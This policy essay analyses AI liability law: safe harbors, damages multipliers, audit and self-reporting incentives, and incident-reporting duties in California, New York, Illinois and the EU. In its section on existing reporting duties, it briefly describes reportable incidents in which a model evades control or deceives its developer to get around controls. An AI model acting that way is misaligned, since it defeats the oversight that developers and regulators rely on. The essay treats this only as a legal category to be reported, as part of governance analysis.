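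The original reward has been reduced to a rule of evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause came from amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It resembles a 2025 argument by the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with good standards.

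An audit therefore helps a developer only as far as it persuades the judge or jury. It could also help the victim, because the clause refers to an audit that the auditor performed, whether or not the developer passed it. The victim could presumably cite an audit in which the auditor had warned the developer of the danger.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill did not explain who identifies a standard or how. It also feared that the clause would pressure companies into buying audits that the bill calls voluntary. But incentives are meant to create pressure, and victims lose nothing from this one. The alliance wanted a guarantee that nobody could use the lack of an audit to establish negligence, but the law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

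### Immunity for disclosure in the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would reward disclosure without requiring an audit. It applies when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. Under the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors if it had published two documents before release and maintained them:

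- A model card, which describes the product's training data, testing, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
- A model specification, which contains the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior, any guiding document the developer used in training, and its guidance to the people who rated the model's answers.

The developer must also tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must explain each redaction in writing.

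Nobody checks these documents in advance, so a court would be the first to examine them, after an injury. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is an easy standard to meet if those cards are poor.

The immunity covers ordinary negligence but not recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Suppose an AI product misses a tumor because its developer carelessly tested it on too few scans, and the model card accurately describes those tests. The patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice, but might recover nothing from anyone if the radiologist used the product with reasonable care. The bill's definition of an error even includes false outputs whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee.

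The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the bill grants blanket immunity, because developers must disclose what professionals need to know to choose their tools. The disclosure could prevent some injuries. For example, a radiologist who knows that a product performs poorly on a certain kind of scan can examine those scans without it. The argument is much weaker when the professional has no practical way to check the product's answer, which will become more common as AI products outperform the people using them.

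The bill also includes a form of self-reporting. A developer that discovers a new and material way in which its product fails has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. Under the bill's current wording, a patient whom the product injures on the tenth day of that period has no claim unless the developer was reckless. The 30 days start only when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that rarely looks for failures will have few to report.

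Lummis introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025. As of April 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and had seen no further action, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Illinois SB 3444 and the largest disasters

Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would protect developers from claims over catastrophes. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

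- Somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

The developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model. At release, it must also have published a report summarizing its test results and what it did about any risks. It could redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets.

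The bill does not require anyone outside the company to check either document. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use third parties, so a developer could comply by stating that it will use none. The protocol must also describe the developer's tests and the level of risk that would prompt action, but because the bill sets no minimum for either, a developer could publish a weak protocol, follow it, and be protected.

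A developer that already has a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or let a federal agency examine its models. The federal examination would at least involve outsiders, but the bill does not require the agency to find the models safe.

With these thresholds, families can sue under ordinary law if a developer's carelessness contributes to 99 deaths in such an event and no other serious injuries, but if one more person dies, none of them can sue unless the developer was reckless. A common argument for limiting liability in disasters is that no company could pay the full amount. The SAFETY Act, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, addresses that problem by requiring insurance so that victims have some money to claim, but SB 3444 has no insurance requirement.

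OpenAI backed the bill (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson argued that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants to expand punitive damages for AI harm, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports his view of the requirement, but the protection is a little less complete than he suggests, since a developer that ignored alarming results from its own tests might well be reckless and so lose it.

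The bill appears to have stalled. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. The bill had received no recorded vote by then.

### Who would bear the loss

The table compares what victims could recover from a developer that met the conditions of each proposal and harmed them through ordinary negligence.

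| Proposal | Harm it covers | Recovery from the developer | Conduct that forfeits protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's full safe harbor | Customers' misuse | Nothing | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Injury and property damage | Nothing | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as enacted | Any harm from AI | Full loss | No protection to forfeit |
| RISE Act | Errors in professional services | Nothing | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud |
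| SB 3444 | Critical harms | Nothing | Intent or recklessness |

Ball's plan, the RISE Act and SB 3444 do almost the opposite of detrebling, which leaves compensation in place. They remove compensation when a developer was merely negligent, but leave a reckless developer exposed to both compensation and punitive damages, because recklessness forfeits the protection and can justify punishment. The proposals therefore deny money mainly to victims who would have received only compensation. The data-breach laws in Connecticut and Texas are closer to detrebling, because they bar only punitive damages.

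Supporters could reply that immunity is the only reward available, since most claims over AI harm carry no damages multiplier to reduce. A legislature could create a multiplier first, but that would probably be harder to pass.

### The case for adding liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, wants states to hold developers liable more often. In 2026 it offered state legislatures two model bills.

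The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* uses nearly the same thresholds as SB 3444 but would have the opposite effect. A catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would be liable for all of the harm, no matter how careful it had been. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the whole amount from any of them. The developer that paid could then recover shares from the others, which antitrust defendants cannot do.

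The bill would not reduce damages for a developer because it had been audited, although a developer that used an audit to prevent a disaster would avoid damages altogether. The threat of damages is limited by what a company can pay, so a developer with $20 billion faces the same practical loss from a $50 billion disaster as from a $500 billion one. The bill also does not require insurance, so it does not guarantee that victims would collect.

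The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is less severe and would make audits relevant to liability. It would treat advanced AI models as products, so that victims could sue over a defective one. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in its "scope, rigor, and independence", as well as the developer's safety protocols and whether people could realistically have stopped the model. Meeting a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. A thorough outside audit would thus improve the developer's chances in court, much as it might under the enacted SB 813, but a victim could still win if the audit had missed the defect.

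The bill would also require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. This matters for any law that rewards audits or self-reporting, because a developer's claims are hard to contradict without records.

Immunity may also weaken scrutiny from insurers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warned that without liability, insurance probably would not make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published their comments, which give their own views, not the institute's. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect its clients and charge the dangerous ones more. That reason largely disappears if a safe harbor blocks the claims.

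Another objection, raised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, is that no certification process can anticipate all the risks of complex AI systems that work in open-ended settings and keep learning. Under a safe harbor written now, whether victims can recover would depend on today's incomplete knowledge. If a certifier missed a danger that nobody had thought to test for, the victims would bear the loss under immunity, whereas the developer would bear it under single damages. Ball would reply that private certifiers can update their standards faster than a legislature or a court can. This may be true, but a faster update does not help someone the model has already injured.

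### Requiring audits without a reward

A legislature can also simply order developers to undergo audits. Illinois did so with SB 315, in the same session in which SB 3444 stalled. SB 315 applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire independent auditors every year to check that they comply with the law, which includes following their own published safety framework. According to the California Assembly committee, auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

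SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, though many of its provisions start in 2028, as Legal Examiner notes. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing claims.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which requires audits but gives developers no liability protection. In the same year, OpenAI also supported liability protection without audits. The companies' support for SB 315 weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for immunity. It doesn't refute the argument, because a company may support a bill that is likely to pass anyway, and may cooperate less with auditors it is required to hire.

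Two federal proposals from June 2026 would require outside review of AI developers, but the California Assembly committee's account of them mentions no reduction in liability. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and allow a federal center to refer problems to the Attorney General. Anthropic published a framework that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that fails safety testing, as it can an unsafe airplane.

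Compulsory audits and incident reports would make a damages discount harder to justify, because the state would be rewarding developers for doing what the law already required. A discount could still reward a stricter, voluntary audit. The June 2026 version of SB 813 might have supported such a discount, since it proposed a basic standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for developers that substantially exceeded it. Legislators removed both standards before the bill passed.

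### Whether the auditors would be reliable

A developer should be rewarded for passing an audit only if the auditor would fail a developer that ought to fail. The enacted SB 813 lets auditors accept fees at market rates from the companies they assess, but it bans fees that depend on the result and requires auditors to be free of the company's control. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer would risk losing that income by reporting that the developer's safeguards are inadequate.

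The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and that the only penalty in the original SB 813 was losing their designation. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, counted itself among the few organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when proposing the similar plan, though the paper states that its views are Ball's alone.

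To discourage lenient certification, Ball would let the government revoke the license of a certifier that negligently passes a dangerous model, and every developer it certified would lose liability protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. The threat is less credible if most leading developers use the same certifier, because the government would have to remove protection from all of them over one company's failure. And if revocation applied only to later harm, people the model had already injured would still have no claim.

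Ball also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their investments in AI companies, limiting the share of staff who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. These measures reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a certifier with no former AI engineers may lack the knowledge to find a serious flaw.

Finding competent auditors is already difficult. Industry groups opposing another California bill called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors and too few resources for complex work. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Assembly committee saw the lack of rules for choosing and supervising auditors as the main obstacle to requiring audits. The Business Software Alliance noted that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, no recognized accreditation and no independent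 validation of an auditor's methods. The state agency could add such requirements before 2028. The alliance would rather have companies assess their own risks instead of using outside auditors.

Anthropic's framework deals more directly with the auditor's financial dependence on its client by suggesting that the government or a shared fund pay for evaluations. Evaluators would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. They would publish a review and could generally publish any concerns, except for confidential information. But each developer would still hire its own evaluator, so a developer could look for a lenient one. A fund would work better if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

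An audit's scope matters as much as who pays for it. SB 813 defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 315, auditors mainly check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. A developer with good records could pass either audit even if its model is dangerous. The earlier SB 813 standards would have covered the model's safety in operation, but that is harder to judge, and auditors are more likely to get it wrong.

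Such a mistake would cost victims only the extra damages under detrebling, but could cost them their whole claim under an immunity law.

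## A damages discount for AI developers, worked through

None of the AI bills offers a smaller damages multiplier, so testing the idea requires an invented law. The following statute is hypothetical:

- A developer that is liable under ordinary tort law for a serious AI harm owes three times the proven loss. A harm is serious if it kills or badly injures someone or destroys at least $10 million of property.
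- A developer that qualifies owes only the actual loss, plus interest from the date of injury. It can qualify through an outside audit before the harm or a prompt report after it.
- Victims recover their attorney's fees in either case.

Congress could enact this for the whole country. A state could also enact it, but each state has its own tort law, so its multiplier would apply only to claims under that state's law.

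### Where the multiplier would come from

One justification for trebling damages, taken from antitrust, is that if wrongdoers often escape, those who get caught should pay more. AI developers could easily escape liability too. In an example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A victim who does know must still show that the developer's choices caused the loss, which is harder because other companies may have modified the model or built it into a product. If only one serious harm in three leads to a judgment, tripling the damages makes up for the other two.

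Gabriel Weil's case for a multiplier rests on disasters that no developer could pay for. A court cannot collect for those afterwards, so Weil would charge the developer for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

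*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged when the developer trained or released the model. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. In Weil's drug-trial example, *N* is $2 billion and each plaintiff suffered 1 percent of the $10 million loss, so each collects $20 million.

The last fraction equals one in that example. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce it by only 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average across all compensable harms. If that average is 0.4, a plaintiff with an *E*ₚ of 0.2 would collect $10 million instead of $20 million. Weil includes this adjustment because companies might otherwise eliminate the small accidents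 that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster much less likely, a problem Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

*N* is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators examine each route to a disaster separately, testing whether the model is capable of it and how likely the model is to take it. The total would be a minimum because it would leave out untested routes. Jurors would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand, without counting the accident itself as evidence.

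Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections. Punitive damages of this kind have no precedent and may violate constitutional due process. Small accidents that share a cause with disasters may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the connection between the accidents and the disasters would be erratic, and the threat of damages would be so unpredictable that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before any model has failed. This reply deals well with the lack of information but less well with inconsistency, because a regulator can apply one estimate to every developer, while each jury makes its own.

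A fixed multiplier of three avoids these estimates, but it accounts for little of the risk of disaster. In the drug trial, it would add $20 million to the award, which is 1 percent of the $2 billion risk. The multiplier is easier to defend as a correction for harms that never lead to a court judgment.

Weil's formula also makes a separate discount less necessary. If better safeguards cut the chance of a disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent, *N* falls from $2 billion to $500 million, and the punitive damages fall with it. The developer benefits from lowering the risk, whether or not anybody has certified its model. Cutting the award to single damages would instead waive the whole $2 billion because an auditor had certified the model.

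### What a certificate does to incentives

Let *h* be the chance that a model causes a serious harm, *q* the chance that the harm leads to a judgment, *m* the damages multiplier and *D* the loss. The developer's expected liability is *h* × *q* × *m* × *D*. Suppose *h* is 3 percent, *q* is one in three, *m* is three and *D* is $1 billion. Expected liability is then $30 million, which equals the expected harm, *h* × *D*, so the developer bears the full cost of the risk it creates.

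Certification reduces *m* to one and expected liability to $10 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $20 million for an audit that does not prevent any harm.

The certificate also weakens a developer's incentive to take later precautions. A precaution that lowers *h* from 3 percent to 2 percent saves society $10 million. It saves an uncertified developer the same amount, but a certified developer only about $3.3 million. If the precaution costs $6 million, the uncertified developer will take it and the certified one will not, unless the audit requires it. This calculation holds *q* constant. Under negligence law, a precaution may also make carelessness harder to prove, which would save the certified developer somewhat more than $3.3 million.

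Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly object that laws protecting companies for meeting a standard tend to reduce the incentive to exceed it, and could freeze safety practices while the field still knows little about what works.

A developer that bears the full cost of its risks doesn't need a discount to buy a useful audit. If a $5 million audit would reveal a cheap repair that lowers *h* by one point, buying the audit saves the developer $10 million. The discount changes the decision mainly when the audit isn't worth its cost or when the developer misjudges the risk.

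Developers in a young industry could plausibly misjudge the risk, but one that underestimates it also undervalues the discount. A developer that believes *h* is 0.5 percent will value the certificate at only $3.3 million and refuse to pay $5 million for an audit. One that knows *h* is 6 percent would pay up to $40 million. The discount therefore appeals most to developers that know their models are dangerous, so the auditor must be willing to turn them away.

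### When the developer cannot pay

A developer cannot pay more than it has. If its assets, including any insurance, are *A*, it pays the smaller of *m* × *D* and *A*. This table shows what a developer with $5 billion would pay after losing a lawsuit:

| Loss | With treble damages | With single damages | Value of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
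| $2 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $4 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |

Once the loss equals or exceeds the developer's assets, the discount saves it nothing, because it would pay everything it has with or without the multiplier. For the same reason, halving a $20 billion disaster would not reduce the damages it pays.

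In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether investors would supply more money. Trout used figures from mid-2025, including a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic, which is now worth many times that. Inability to pay is therefore less of a concern for the leading developers in a $20 billion disaster, but it still matters for smaller developers, and for all developers in a $1 trillion disaster.

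Trout also warns against relying too heavily on the asset calculation, which ignores the future profits that a bankrupt company would lose. Competition may matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their AI companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The $20 million discount in the example is less than half a percent of the estimated $5 billion or more that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. A developer that fears losing its lead might give up the discount to release a model a few weeks earlier.

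The statute could raise *A* by requiring certified developers to carry insurance. Ordinary policies would not be enough, because they almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies set up a nonprofit insurer to cover one another, and that insurers sell catastrophe bonds, which pass part of a disaster's cost to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) also proposes catastrophe bonds.

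Single damages would help here because limiting punitive damages makes liability easier to insure. But scholars disagree about whether such limits benefit society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* agrees with Weil and recommends expanding punitive damages for uninsurable disasters.

Trout instead proposes charging developers in advance. The government would cover the largest disasters and collect a fee for each training run, set by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. A discount for safer developers would keep its value however large a later disaster was, because they would pay the fee beforehand. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. An earlier government program for nuclear plants based its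 fees on each plant's power output, so they gave operators no reason to improve safety except by cutting output.

### Terms for the audit

The certificate should cover one version of a model, together with its safeguards and permitted uses. Certifying the whole company would be simpler, but a company can release a safe model in March and a dangerous one in June. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version, and that release could also end the certificate.

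The certificate should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 12 months, because people find new ways to misuse models that have not changed. The date of the harm should determine the damages. If the certificate runs from March 2027 to March 2028, a victim injured in February 2028 gets single damages, while one injured that April gets treble damages unless the developer has renewed it. The SAFETY Act instead protects anti-terrorism technology for as long as a customer keeps using it. That would be a poor rule for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix the downloaded copies.

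A developer should lose the discount if it misled the auditor, broke the conditions of the certificate, hid a serious flaw it found later, or acted recklessly. But if every small breach voided the certificate, filing a document one day late could cost the developer $2 billion. The law could reserve treble damages for deception, recklessness and breaches that contributed to the harm, and raise the multiplier to 1.5 for lesser failures. ACPERA has no intermediate multiplier, which is one reason leniency applicants and plaintiffs fight over whether the applicant cooperated enough.

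The developer should have to prove that it held a valid certificate and met the conditions, since it has the records. A victim who alleges deception should have to prove it, but would need the developer's test results to do so, so the statute would have to require developers to keep those results and hand them over. The judge could then rule on the certificate before trial, so that both sides know whether they are negotiating over $1 billion or $3 billion. The judge could reopen the question if evidence of deception emerged.

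*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that responsible developers would benefit from documenting their safety work even without a discount. It cites research on the nuclear industry, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability. The paper also proposes certification by a federal body, with caps on liability as a possible reward. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear operators owe for an accident.

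Weil rejects that model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would ensure the safety of a highly capable AI system. The history of nuclear regulation also gives reason for caution about audits. According to Kierans and colleagues, Japan's nuclear oversight system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to follow formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

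### Terms for self-reporting

Suppose a model has caused a $1 billion loss, and only its developer knows. If the developer stays silent, it has a one-in-three chance of owing $3 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. If it reports the loss and helps the victims win, it owes $1 billion for certain, so it has no financial reason to prefer either choice. If the chance of a judgment without a report were only 10 percent, the expected cost of silence would be $300 million, much less than the cost of reporting.

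Reporting costs the developer less than staying silent only if *q* × *m* exceeds the chance that victims win after a report. A multiplier that exactly offsets missed judgments therefore gives the developer no reason to report. The law would need either a higher multiplier for hidden harm or a measure that makes discovery more likely.

An audit discount can make silence even more attractive. If a certified developer pays single damages whether or not it reports, silence costs it only $333 million. A statute that offers both routes to single damages therefore needs to let a certified developer keep the discount only if it reports serious harm promptly. The statute could also make any developer that knowingly hides a serious harm pay five times the loss. The table shows the effect before any harm has occurred, using the earlier figures and assuming that a report always leads to a judgment.

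| Developer | Chance of judgment | Multiplier | Expected liability | Saving from lowering *h* by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified, under the original statute | 1/3 | 3 | $30 million | $10 million |
| Certified, with no condition to report | 1/3 | 1 | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Certified and reports every serious harm | 1 | 1 | $30 million | $10 million |
| Uncertified and hides every serious harm | 1/3 | 5 | $50 million | $16.7 million |

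Linking the two routes solves much of the incentive problem. A certified developer that reports harm still saves $20 million compared with an uncertified one that hides it, and it again gains the full $10 million from the precaution. If its help raises the victims' chance of winning to only two in three, the precaution saves it $6.7 million, still twice as much as under the audit discount alone.

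The deadline should allow for uncertainty. A developer could file a short notice within days and add details later, much as a cartel member reserves its place with a marker before completing its application. The developer should also have to tell the victims, because someone who does not know that a model emptied their bank account would not find out from a confidential report to an agency. Like ACPERA applicants, the developer should give victims relevant records and access to witnesses, and it could let their experts test the model.

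A near miss causes no loss, so there are no damages to reduce. The statute could instead encourage developers to report near misses by making reporting a condition of the discount for later harm. A developer that hid a near miss in May would then owe treble damages if the same flaw injured someone in September.

Reports can also help plaintiffs. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers may avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could later help prove negligence. They suggest that legislatures require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or impose liability without fault for some risks.

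A narrower option is to bar plaintiffs from using the report as an admission but still give them the underlying logs and test results. The NCRPA similarly keeps a venture's filing confidential but does not protect the test results in the members' own files. If the law protected everything in a report, a developer could shield damaging facts by including them.

### Who would expose a silent developer

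Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. A developer with a faulty model may have no accomplice, but one of its employees could come forward. If that risk raises *q* from one in three to one in two, silence at treble damages has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for reporting. A credible threat of disclosure can therefore strengthen the incentive to report, as a higher multiplier would.

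California's Senate Bill 53 protects some of these employees, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

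An engineer on another team who notices the danger lacks this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations, but a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. Senate Bill 53 also gives whistleblowers no share of the money recovered, unlike the antitrust reward program and the False Claims Act. Under the hypothetical statute, even 1 percent of the extra $2 billion in a treble award would give an informant $20 million.

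Outside testers could also press developers to disclose dangers, but the California protection applies to employees, and a tester's contract may forbid speaking out. The hypothetical statute could void such clauses when a tester reports a serious danger to the government. It could also require the certifying auditor to report any danger the developer did not disclose by the deadline. That would make dangers harder to hide, though developers might then show their auditors less.

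### Existing duties to report

California and the European Union already require some developers to report incidents, and New York will soon do the same. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

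The two states also define a critical safety incident in the same way. It must involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it must be one of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct or a model that evades control.
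- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers near misses. If the AI system in Weil's drug trial had deceived only the hospital, and the hospital had caught the deception before anyone took the drug, the developer would not have to report it. The developer also would not have to report $900 million in property damage that involved no injury and no reportable deception. A discount could encourage reports in both situations.

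The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities could cause widespread harm, to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider's reports should eventually include any data on near misses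 that appear connected to the incident.

A damages discount for reporting may be useful even where reporting is compulsory, because the American penalties for failing to report are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Both states' fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a developer hides an incident that caused $1 billion in harm, a $1 million fine is 0.1% of what it might owe the victims.

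Losing the discount would be a much stronger penalty. If a developer that broke the reporting law also lost its right to single damages, failing to report an incident could cost it an extra $2 billion. The state would then enforce the reporting duty through the discount, and could save any additional reward for steps the law does not require, such as notifying victims. Notification matters because both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

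A discount could more usefully reward audits, because not every state requires them. An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois will require annual audits, so a discount there should depend on an audit stricter than the law requires. A state that added its own damages multiplier would also complicate a disputed area of law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard is already in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

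### Whether the bargain is worth offering

The discount would not reduce what victims can recover under current law. Most AI claims carry single damages today, so the developer in the example already has an expected liability of $10 million and saves only $3.3 million by taking the precaution. A certified developer would be in the same position, and its victims would still recover their full loss. Only developers that refused scrutiny would owe more. If the discount also depended on reporting, certified developers would have more reason to be careful than they do now.

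Legislators might also find it easier to pass treble damages if careful developers could avoid them. Insurance could make the reward immediate, because an insurer that expects to pay out less in claims for a certified developer can lower that developer's premium this year. That could influence managers who give little thought to a lawsuit that may never come. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers are better than young companies at taking rare disasters seriously.

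But a legislature that can enact treble damages could apply them to every developer, certified or not. On the figures in the example, developers would then bear the full cost of their risks and buy any audit worth the money. Courts would not have to decide which certificates were valid, and no developer could escape two-thirds of its liability by satisfying an auditor who had missed the danger.

The discount could even leave society worse off than current law. Suppose the audit costs $15 million. Every developer in the example would buy it, because it avoids $20 million in expected liability. Each percentage point of *h* represents $10 million of expected harm, so the audit must lower *h* by at least 1.5 points, half the original risk, to prevent enough harm to cover its cost. If it lowers *h* by less, and the law brings in no useful reports, society is worse off even though each developer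 saves money.
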